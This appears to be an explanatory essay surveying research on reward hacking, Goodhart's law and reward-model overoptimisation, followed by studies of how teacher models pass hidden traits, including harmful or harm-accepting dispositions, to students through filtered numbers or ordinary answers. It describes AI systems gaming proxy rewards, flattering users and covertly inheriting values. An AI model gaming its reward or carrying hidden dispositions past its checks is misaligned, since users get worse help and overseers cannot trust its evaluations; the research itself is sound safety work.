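Meta's reward model could usually distinguish replies that users had given a heart from those they hadn't, yet training on it produced a chatbot that said "Bye!" to people who weren't leaving. Developers normally test a reward model on answers like those in the recorded conversations. But training a successor on that model pushes it towards the highest-scoring answers, which are likely to include the ones the model overrates most.

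Suppose Ruth's reward model gives 999 in every 1,000 possible weeks exactly the right score, between 0 and 5, but wrongly gives the other, a bad week, a 10. An assistant that picks a week at random has a 0.1% chance of offering her a bad one. If it draws 1,000 weeks at random and offers the one with the highest score, the chance rises to 63%, and with 5,000 draws it reaches 99.3%, with no change to the reward model's accuracy.

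Training makes this worse because it changes which answers the successor produces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), explains that strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data. On those answers, superficial signs of quality can dominate the score. A single number also can't record everything people care about, so a sound proof and a fabricated one may score the same. Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces are an extreme case of the same problem.

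### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings.

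Goodhart's law doesn't specify which measures fail or when. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of *reward hacking*, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results by the true reward. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under the proxy, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ the total under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

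$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is unhackable if there are no two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy score but makes the result worse.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the robot's owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never reverses the owner's ranking. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms, which the owner prefers. Leaving out rooms is safe here as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the proxy counts.

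The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't. The main theorem covers policies that can also choose at random, as language models do. It states that if a system can adopt any policy, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are when one of the two rewards treats every policy as equally good.

A small example shows why random choice matters. Suppose three possible weeks are worth 10, 9 and 0 to Ruth, and the proxy scores them 10, 1 and 0. The proxy ranks the weeks correctly, but a coin toss between the best and worst weeks averages 5 under both rewards. An assistant that switches from the middle week to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy score from 1 to 5 and lowers the value to Ruth from 9 to 5. To rule out all such conflicts, the proxy would have to score the middle week at exactly 9, or keep the same proportions on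 another scale.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds if the developer considers only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones. But if the system must choose from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist.

The theorem doesn't imply that training against a hackable reward will lead to hacking. The definition counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely training is to find it. Even a reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if the robot could solve climate change instead, since that policy would have low proxy reward and high true reward. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, and they note that developers have usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment.

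*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this notion of unhackability too restrictive and asks for a threshold. A reward that is simply the true one with its sign reversed would also lead to terrible results, but nobody would have considered it a proxy to begin with. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the alternative definition, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training. Hacking is possible if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse than that reference:

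$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether training will leave users worse off than before. However, it doesn't count losses along the way, so a successor that becomes very helpful and then loses most of the improvement still passes.

### A large model in place of people

Measuring how the true reward changes during training requires human judgements at many stages, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these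 labels. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. This is *overoptimisation*, and the researchers wanted to predict when it would begin. They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}.$$

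The sum runs over all possible answers $y$. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If the old model gave each of two answers half the time and the new one always gives the first, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the new model always gives an answer that the old one gave once in a thousand tries, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9.

They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. No training takes place, and the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The other method was reinforcement learning. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

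$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Broadly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the earlier uses of $\beta$.

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n gives these results.

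| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.0 | 0 |

The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers. Choosing from ten answers already gives 72% of the peak gain, and choosing from 60,000 loses only 7% of it. The gain disappears at $d = \alpha/\beta = 5$, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers, so with these values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, best-of-n is hard to over-optimise by accident.

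Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each step starts from the policy the last one produced. The gain in its formula peaks where $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when $d \approx 2.7$ and falls to zero at $d \approx 7.4$. The same $d$ doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

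There is good evidence for the best-of-n formula within this experiment. The researchers chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so their gold scores held up under more optimisation. More data also helped, although a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training against the proxy than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. The researchers tested only those two sizes.

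### Noise and wrong lessons

Two kinds of error could explain the curve. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise that has nothing to do with it, and both follow a bell curve. Some of the highest-scoring answers are then good and others are just lucky. Each extra point of proxy score raises the expected gold score by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

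If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, each extra point of proxy score brings an average of 0.8 points of gold score. With this error alone, the successor is always less good than it appears, but further optimisation never makes it worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in gold score mainly to a different error, in which the proxy has learned a pattern that holds only within its training data. For example, longer answers might always have been better in that data, so the proxy rewards length even after extra length stops helping.

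"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that its experiment leaves out another source of overoptimisation, the difference between what labellers choose and what they want. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, but Ruth may click on an answer that isn't what she wants. The systems tested were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the paper's formulas may fail for systems that can.

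Training directly on comparisons doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of people's. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### How far a given record can take a successor

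Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. No method that learns from $M$ comparisons and keeps within a KL divergence of $K$ can gain more than

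$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to any one request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With 100,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the second term is about 7.6, so moving further than that from the original model can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 9.9.

For best-of-n, the divergence is roughly $\ln n - 1$, so a developer with ten times the data can justify choosing from about ten times as many answers. The gain grows much more slowly. If it is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, increasing $M$ from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only 41%.

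Aouad and colleagues also checked this with simulated people, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. But a curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to the square-root result to choose between them. For the larger proxies, the square-root curve fit better when the labels had no errors. The experiments clearly show that returns diminish fast, but the exact law is less certain. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from an existing model and didn't train a new policy.

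### When the calendar is full

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the fall with geometry. It represents each policy as a point, determined by how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. All possible policies together fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the first steps of training normally improve both.

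The trouble starts when training reaches a side of the shape. It can't continue in the same direction, so it moves along the side in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lead away from what people want.

As a simplified example, suppose Ruth has 12 free hours in her calendar. A supplier call takes two hours and makes her 1 point better off. A check-in takes one hour and irritates her, leaving her 0.2 points worse off. The proxy gives 1 point for either. Starting from an empty calendar, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to add both at the same rate. After four of each, the calendar is full, the proxy is 8, and Ruth is 3.2 points better off. The assistant can now raise the proxy only by replacing a supplier call with two check-ins. Each swap adds 1 point to the proxy and leaves her 1.4 points worse off. After four swaps she has twelve check-ins and no calls, the proxy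 is 12, and she is 2.4 points worse off than with an empty calendar.

The proxy was just as wrong at the start, but the error did little harm while there was spare time. Once the spare time ran out, any additional check-ins took time away from calls.

Karwowski and colleagues use this to derive a rule for stopping early. The developer first sets an upper limit, $\theta$, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops as soon as the proxy gained per unit of distance moved falls below

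$$\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert,$$

where $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$ is the steepest possible rate of gain. In Ruth's case that rate is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, and the true angle is about 56°, so the threshold is 1.18. Sliding along the edge gains only 0.45 per unit of distance, so the assistant stops as soon as the calendar is full. But if the developer had believed that the angle was at most 15°, the threshold would have been 0.37, and the assistant would have gone on to make all four swaps.

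The researchers tested the theory on small artificial problems, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards and no people, real or simulated. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the problem. It stops as soon as any reward within the angle might start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising, so it suits cases where a fall would be very harmful. The rule would also be hard to apply to a language model, because the developer would have to estimate how often the model takes each action in every situation.

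### Rare and enormous errors

Another theory concerns the size of the reward model's largest errors. In a distribution with a *light tail*, such as adult height, extreme values are vanishingly rare, and nobody is ten times as tall as average. Wealth has a *heavy tail*, so a few people are many thousands of times richer than average. If a reward model's errors are distributed like wealth, the highest scores will mostly go to answers it has enormously overrated.

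El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the score as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is an error independent of it, and study the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring options. When goal and error both follow a bell curve, this correlation falls very slowly as selection gets stricter. When the error has a heavy enough tail, the correlation can become negative. For such errors, they suggest that selecting a smaller share of options than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ may do harm, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and goal across all options. If $\rho$ is 0.9, that share is roughly the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a $\rho$ of 0.99995. Best-of-n with 1,400 answers is stricter still, since it takes the top 0.07%.

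In practice, errors often depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) therefore drop the assumption of independence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If the goal and the error jointly follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the basic result still holds. The score becomes less informative among the top options, but the goal keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, the goal stays below some limit short of its maximum, however high the score goes. In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum.

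They construct an example of the strong form in which the goal can't be negative, the error has a heavy tail, and large errors occur mostly where the goal is small. Among options that score above a high threshold $m$, the average value of the goal is about

$$\left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. Before any selection the average is 1. With $\eta = 1$ and $b = 3$, it is about 0.01 among options scoring above 10. With $b = 4$ it is about 0.001, so here the lighter tail does more damage. When the tail is lighter, a very large error is likely only where the goal is even closer to zero, so selecting for high scores picks out those cases.

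This example is artificial, but learned rewards could plausibly have similar errors. A reward model is most likely to be badly wrong about bizarre calendars, such as one with two hundred five-minute meetings, and bizarre calendars are usually bad.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the tails of actual reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. That is reassuring, but performance on the real goal can still fall. The gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment, which couldn't have happened if the errors had been both light-tailed and independent of the goal. A reward model that increasingly overrates answers as they get longer can cause a fall without any single enormous error. Kwa and colleagues also warn that future reward signals could have heavy tails, since many real-world quantities do.

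### Accurate reward models that teach badly

Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly, but a successor's training also depends on the size of the gap between their scores. Suppose the old model gives a frank answer and a flattering one equally often, and two reward models correctly score the frank answer higher, one by 0.01 and the other by 1. Under the usual training objective, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the old model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first reward model raises the frank answer's share from 50% to about 52%, and the second raises it to more than 99.9%.

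The developer could lower $\beta$ to strengthen the first reward model's effect on the successor's frankness, but that would strengthen its other effects too. If the model also scores tidy answers 0.1 higher than untidy ones, the successor will learn to be tidy long before it learns to be frank. A developer who looked only at accuracy wouldn't notice this.

A reward model's loss on held-out comparisons may be a more useful measure than its accuracy, since loss depends on how confident the model is as well as on whether it ranks each pair correctly. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found only weak evidence for this, and their held-out comparisons came from the same source as the training data. Neither loss nor accuracy on such comparisons tests a reward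 model on the answers that a trained successor will give.

### Retraining the reward model as the successor changes

The obvious way to test a reward model on the successor's new answers is to collect judgements of them and retrain it. Christiano and colleagues did this when they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and Cursor's short release cycle keeps its data close to the current model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer divides a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one, the gold score becomes

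$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k.$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a single run to $d \approx 7.4$ ends with no gain. Four stages covering the same distance would gain about 5.1.

That is an estimate, not an experimental result, and it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances simply add up. The formula also implies unlimited improvement from ever shorter stages, which can't be right, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance. In this estimate, retraining reduces only the damage that $\beta$ describes, not the random noise that makes a successor look better than it is.

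Retraining also does nothing about errors in the judgements themselves. If users prefer flattery, each new batch of comparisons will contain that preference, and each new reward model will learn it. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe a further risk that the evaluator and the policy adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots. Retraining therefore works best for mistakes that people recognise when they see them. For example, Ruth would certainly object to two hundred five-minute meetings, and the next reward model would learn from her objection.

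### Penalties, ensembles and early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that the usual KL penalty for moving away from the original model raised the successor's proxy score at any given divergence, but did not improve its gold score. The penalty's effect was similar to stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. Suppose the old model gives a useless answer once in a million tries, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer at 1,000. A successor that gives it 1% of the time gains 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. In the best-of-n example, a divergence of 1.4 raised the reward by less than 1 point. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors have heavy tails, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty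 while being no more useful than the original model. They also show that when errors have light tails, relaxing the penalty can make the best policy arbitrarily useful.

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose three models score a flattering answer at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and a frank one at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The flattering answer has the higher average, but the frank one wins if each answer is judged by its lowest score. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers as showing that ensembles and similar cautious methods can reduce overoptimisation, and the title of one says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The method can't detect an error that all the models share. If all three learned from users who like flattery, they may all score the flattering answer at 0.9.

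To stop optimisation early, a developer needs some sign that the true reward has begun to fall, and the proxy reward doesn't provide one. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate this point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. They are right that nobody can find the point from a reward model alone, but a developer doesn't always need to know it in advance. She can ask people to judge the successor at intervals during training and return to an earlier version if the results get worse. The argument for a limit is strongest for systems whose mistakes would be irreversible, or that could hide a decline from the people judging them.

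Such a check needs about 1,500 judgements of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the share of people who prefer the successor has fallen from 60% to 55%. The judges also have to apply a better standard than the reward's, which the users in OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update didn't do.

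## How the first system's own values and errors pass to its successor

Checking every version of a successor by hand takes many human judgements, so developers often give part of the work to an existing model. That model may write examples for the successor to copy or evaluate the successor's answers. In both cases, its own dispositions can enter the training data along with its users' preferences. Researchers call training one model on another's outputs *distillation*. In their terms, the first system is the teacher and its successor is the student.

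### Owls in a list of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists. The copy became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Traits also passed on through code and written-out reasoning, and models with harmful tendencies passed those on too.

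In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues repeated the experiment with cats, using 100,000 number lists from each teacher. When asked which animal they loved, the students named a cat in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model. When the teacher was instead instructed to hate cats, its students still named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers. Apparently they had learned that cats were important but not whether to love or hate them. The attitude did pass on for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

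A successor might learn which topics matter to the first system without learning what the first system favors or opposes. For a developer who cares about values, this may be worse than the successor learning nothing. For example, if the first system works hard to keep a user's mornings free, its successor might learn only that mornings matter and fill them with appointments.

A developer who audits a student trained on a small pilot dataset can miss teacher traits that would appear with more data. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, induced preferences for 16 animals and varied the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, the teacher's animal stood out from all the others in only 2 of the 16 cases, and a teacher that loved tigers might produce a student that leaned towards lions. With 40,000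 examples, it stood out in 14. Repeating a small set of examples more often had much less effect than adding new ones. Another test gave the teacher an "evil" instruction and used language models to judge the students' answers. Students of an ordinary teacher gave unsafe answers 2% of the time, compared with 10.7% for students of the evil teacher after 10,000 unrelated examples and 33.7% after 40,000.

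### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues gave a theorem that explains how numbers can carry a preference when teacher and student start from the same weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta_T$ to those weights. Its outputs on any input then change by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. With squared error, that step is

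$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs were. If the teacher's change was a training step that increased its preference for owls, the student's step either increases the student's preference for owls too or leaves it unchanged.

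A toy model has only two weights. The first sets its preference for owls, and its number output is the first weight plus twice the second. If the teacher's first weight rises by 1, its number output also rises by 1. A student with the same starting point could match this output by adjusting either weight, but a training step raises both, in the ratio 1 to 2, so its preference for owls rises too. In a student with a different starting point, the number output might be twice the second weight minus the first. Training that student to raise its output by the same amount would lower its preference for owls.

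The proof covers a single training step. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) builds a longer analysis on the single-step case, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from its starting point. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a full training run. Their network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student was trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it could then read 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% by guessing.

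The training steps pulled the student only very slightly towards the trait, and about a fifth of them didn't pull it that way, yet this pull accounted for nearly all of the student's ability to read digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed towards reading digits, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, though it matched the spare outputs as well as before. A gentler remedy, which kept the student close to its original outputs early in training, left accuracy at 49%. The first remedy worked better, but it requires a measure of the trait, so it can't help a developer who doesn't know what the teacher might be passing on.

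In language models the inherited change may be fairly simple. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an instruction to love an animal works much like adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change in that direction removed more than half of the trait. When an animal's vector couldn't change the original model's preference, as with raccoons and giraffes, students didn't pick up the preference either. Different models represent concepts in different directions, which would explain why transfer between them so often fails.

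### Transfer between different models

The theorem and several failed attempts to get transfer between unrelated models led many researchers to think that a shared starting point was necessary, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) states this outright. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without a shared starting point. They trained thousands of small student models on numbers from teachers that favoured an animal, and compared them with control students whose numbers came from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical rise in probability among those students.

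| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

When both the weights and the data order differed, chance alone would rarely have put more than about 2% of students above every control, so the effect is real. It is usually very small, although one student in that row gained 61 points.

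These results don't contradict the theorem, which shows that a shared start is enough for transfer but not that it is required. They do conflict with the earlier failures, and much of that conflict comes from how Tang and colleagues searched for transfer. They tried a wide range of training settings and tested whether unusually strong students appeared more often than expected by chance, so they could detect effects that an average over a few runs would hide. Their models were also small and had not been trained as chatbots, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the students' language.

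The numbers may also have carried the preference through how often they appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that appeared as often as the teacher's first numbers had. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in the Pythia family of models, but only 5–36% in the OLMo family. In earlier studies, shuffling the numbers from larger chat models removed most of the effect.

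Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its own probabilities for each next word. Under this method, transfer appeared in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names even where no animal appears in the text, so part of the training signal was related to animals but hidden from anyone reading the text. In a version of the test that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing animal names from the signal sharply reduced transfer and almost eliminated it from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

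### Opinions and dispositions in ordinary answers

Developers train assistants on other models' answers to school maths and general knowledge questions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such answers also passes on the opinions of the model that wrote them. They made pairs of teacher models that took opposite sides on US survey questions, for instance one that gave the usual Democratic answers and one that gave the usual Republican answers. Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three tests unrelated to opinions, and smaller models learned to reproduce the answers.

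The paired teachers differed by an average of 62.8 percentage points in how often they took the first group's side. Their students differed by 5.6, 3.6 or 1.5 points, depending on the model, which is between 2% and 9% of the teachers' gap. The direction of the difference was consistent across all three tests and across groups defined by party, education and religion.

Part of this gap may reflect how the options were numbered rather than opinion. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the survey options, the opinions they had trained into models usually reversed too, which suggests that the models had learned to favour certain option numbers. On one test, paired teachers differed by as much as 65 points in how often they answered "1". A habit of picking "1" can't be the whole explanation, because the transfer also occurred through maths solutions and questions with lettered options.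 But a gap of a few points on a numbered survey is weak evidence that a student has acquired a political outlook.

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) reports a stronger effect. Tang and Yen trained two versions of the language model Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people when that served its task and the other to avoid the risk. Both versions then answered thousands of science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

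The students were tested on ManagerBench, where a model acting as a manager must choose between its objective and avoiding harm to people. The harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm in 56% of cases and the harm-accepting one in 25%. Their students differed nearly as much, although they had different base models from their teachers. The figures were 59% and 31% for the students built on Qwen2.5-7B, and 52% and 28% for those built on Granite-4.1-8B. These gaps are roughly 88% and 75% of the teachers' gap, compared with less than a tenth in the survey experiment. The two studies differ in the trait, the teachers and the kind of answers, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

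Transfer was weaker from a second pair of teachers, built on a Mistral model, whose Granite students hardly differed from one another. The disposition also did not spread to all safety behavior, since students of the harm-accepting teacher were not consistently more willing to answer harmful requests.

Tang and Yen then looked for the part of the answers that passed on the disposition. At about 2% of positions, the teacher that wrote the answer would choose a different word from the other teacher. The researchers left those positions out of the training and, for comparison, also trained with the same number of random positions left out.

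| Student | Positions left out | Gap in harm avoidance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Where the teachers differ | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Where the teachers differ | 9.5 |

The filter helped without measurably reducing the students' accuracy. But a human reader could never have applied it, because the words that revealed a teacher's disposition included "how" and "rather", and "how" indicated the harm-accepting teacher in only some of the places where it appeared. The filter also requires comparison with a second teacher of the opposite disposition, which a developer who suspects nothing won't have built.

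Even after another model rewrote the answers, students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified one in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. Training the students afterwards on preferences for safer answers made them all more cautious but didn't close this gap, which shrank only from 14.6 points to 12.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers backfired, and every student then avoided harm in fewer than 8% of cases.

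### When the first system is the judge

A developer could avoid the teacher's text by having the student write and the teacher score the result. Tang and Yen also tried this, and a gap of 7 to 9 points remained. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that a harmful disposition passed more strongly this way than when students copied the teacher's answers. In their experiments, the teacher determined where the student misbehaved, and the choice of data controlled how much. They conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's own alignment as well as the content of the data.

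In those experiments the teacher scored every word. More often, developers ask a model which of two whole answers is better, and use its choices in place of people's to train a reward model. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), people wrote principles and the model applied them to produce the labels. *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels with human ones. On a summarising task, people preferred the system trained on AI labels to the one without preference training 71% of the time, and preferred the system trained on human labels to that same baseline 73% of the time.

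An AI judge can be about as useful as a human one on familiar tasks, and some of its errors are easy to remove. Suppose answer B is better than answer A by 0.1, but the judge adds 0.2 to whichever answer it reads first. It prefers A by 0.1 when A comes first and B by 0.3 when B does, and averaging the two results gives the correct 0.1 for B. If the judge instead adds 0.2 to A because A is written in the judge's own style, it prefers A by 0.1 in both orders, so averaging doesn't remove the error. A successor trained on such labels learns to write like the judge. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found this second kind of error in 2024, when language models scored their own writing above text that people considered equally good.

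In *recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person still judges each AI system, but with help from other AI systems. Ruth can't evaluate a system that negotiates hundred-page supplier contracts on her own, so the developer first trains one that explains a single clause, which she can evaluate. With its help she can judge a system that compares whole contracts, and with help from both she can judge the negotiator. Leike and colleagues hope that each helper has a narrower and easier job than the system it helps to evaluate.

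As with ensembles of reward models, the danger is an error that all the helpers share. If three helpers each miss 10% of bad clauses independently, all three miss only one bad clause in a thousand, but if they share a blind spot, all three miss the same 10%. Because the negotiator trains on Ruth's approval, it is then rewarded for putting its worst terms in the kinds of clauses the helpers miss. Helpers are most likely to share a blind spot when a developer trains them from one base model or on one another's answers.

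### A stronger student and a weaker supervisor

Sooner or later the successor will be more capable than whatever supervises it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, its much weaker predecessor. They measured the share of the lost performance that the student recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

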